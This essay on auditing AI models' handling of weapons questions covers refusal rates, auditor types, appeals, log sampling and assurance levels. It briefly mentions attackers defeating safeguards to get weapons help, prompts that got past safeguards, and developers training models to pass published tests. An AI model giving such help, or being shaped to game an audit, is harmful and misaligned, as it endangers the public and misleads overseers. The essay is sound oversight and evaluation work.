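Anyone with an account can see refusals, so outsiders could run much of this audit without permission. But asking hundreds of missile questions from one account could get it flagged, and GPT-6 Astra can refuse more dual-use requests from flagged users, so the audit could cause the refusals it was counting. Spreading the questions over many accounts would help, but would look like an attempt to hide a weapons project. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours that protect auditors who act in good faith. For weapons questions, a company could promise not to ban registered test accounts, as long as it couldn't recognise them and treat them more leniently.

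| Auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Has the logs and can test every safeguard | Chooses what to measure and publish | Anthropic's refusal rate for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| A government body | Can use secret knowledge | Has national interests | The Korea AI Safety Institute's work with Lee and colleagues |
| An independent evaluator | Can compare companies on the same questions | Rarely sees logs or internal rules | Scale AI's leaderboard |
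| Refused users, through appeals | Bring real questions | Report only mistaken refusals | Anthropic's appeals for banned accounts |

Company reports can leave out the information that matters most to analysts. For example, Anthropic's refusal rate for Fable 5.1 excludes classifier blocks, which an outside auditor would have encountered when testing the public product.

Government experts are hardest to replace when the questions concern nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's work with the NNSA on a classifier showed. They are less suited to judging whether an assistant treats countries equally, because an official may see a question about a rival's silos as useful research and the same question about their own country's silos as spying. Hiding the country's name from the graders helps, as does using a panel from several countries. Such a panel could grade all the analysis questions, but its American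 members might need an export licence to show foreign colleagues an answer that contained working guidance code.

Independent evaluators have so far concentrated on whether attackers can defeat safeguards. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of four leading models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The ranking measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It doesn't cover conventional weapons or consider the analysts whom stronger safeguards might block.

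Appeals could supply realistic questions from people whom a model wrongly refused, which these tests lack. They can't be used to estimate error rates, because most people probably rephrase the question or give up, and a weapons builder who got help has no reason to complain. A company could make appeals more useful by letting users contest a single blocked answer and passing the disputed questions, with permission, to an outside panel.

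Publishing the design requests that got past a model's safeguards would tell weapons builders what to ask, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. Scale AI keeps about half of its more than 1,010 harmful prompts private. In a weapons audit, only the design requests have to stay secret. Requests for range estimates and assessments of test claims are legitimate, so the auditor can publish them with every answer and let analysts anywhere check the grading. The auditor should still hold back some of these questions for later audits, in case developers train on the published ones.

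Outside auditors need the company's logs for some measurements, such as how many analysts a model refuses each month. They can't calculate that number from test results alone, because only the logs contain the mix of questions people really ask. An auditor could grade a random sample of refused weapons conversations after software removes personal details. Random sampling would work badly for finding answers that wrongly gave design help, because they are probably rare. If one answered conversation in 1,000 contained such help, a grader would read about 1,000 to find one, so planted test requests are more efficient.

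Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for auditors' access to AI companies. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would gain business from these proposals. But their main argument, that companies shouldn't grade their own work, is sound when a company reports how often it wrongly refuses its customers' requests.

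Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. An audit of weapons questions would become outdated especially fast after a change to a classifier, which can block questions the underlying model would still answer. Rerunning the same few hundred matched requests after each change would show whether the line had moved and for whom.
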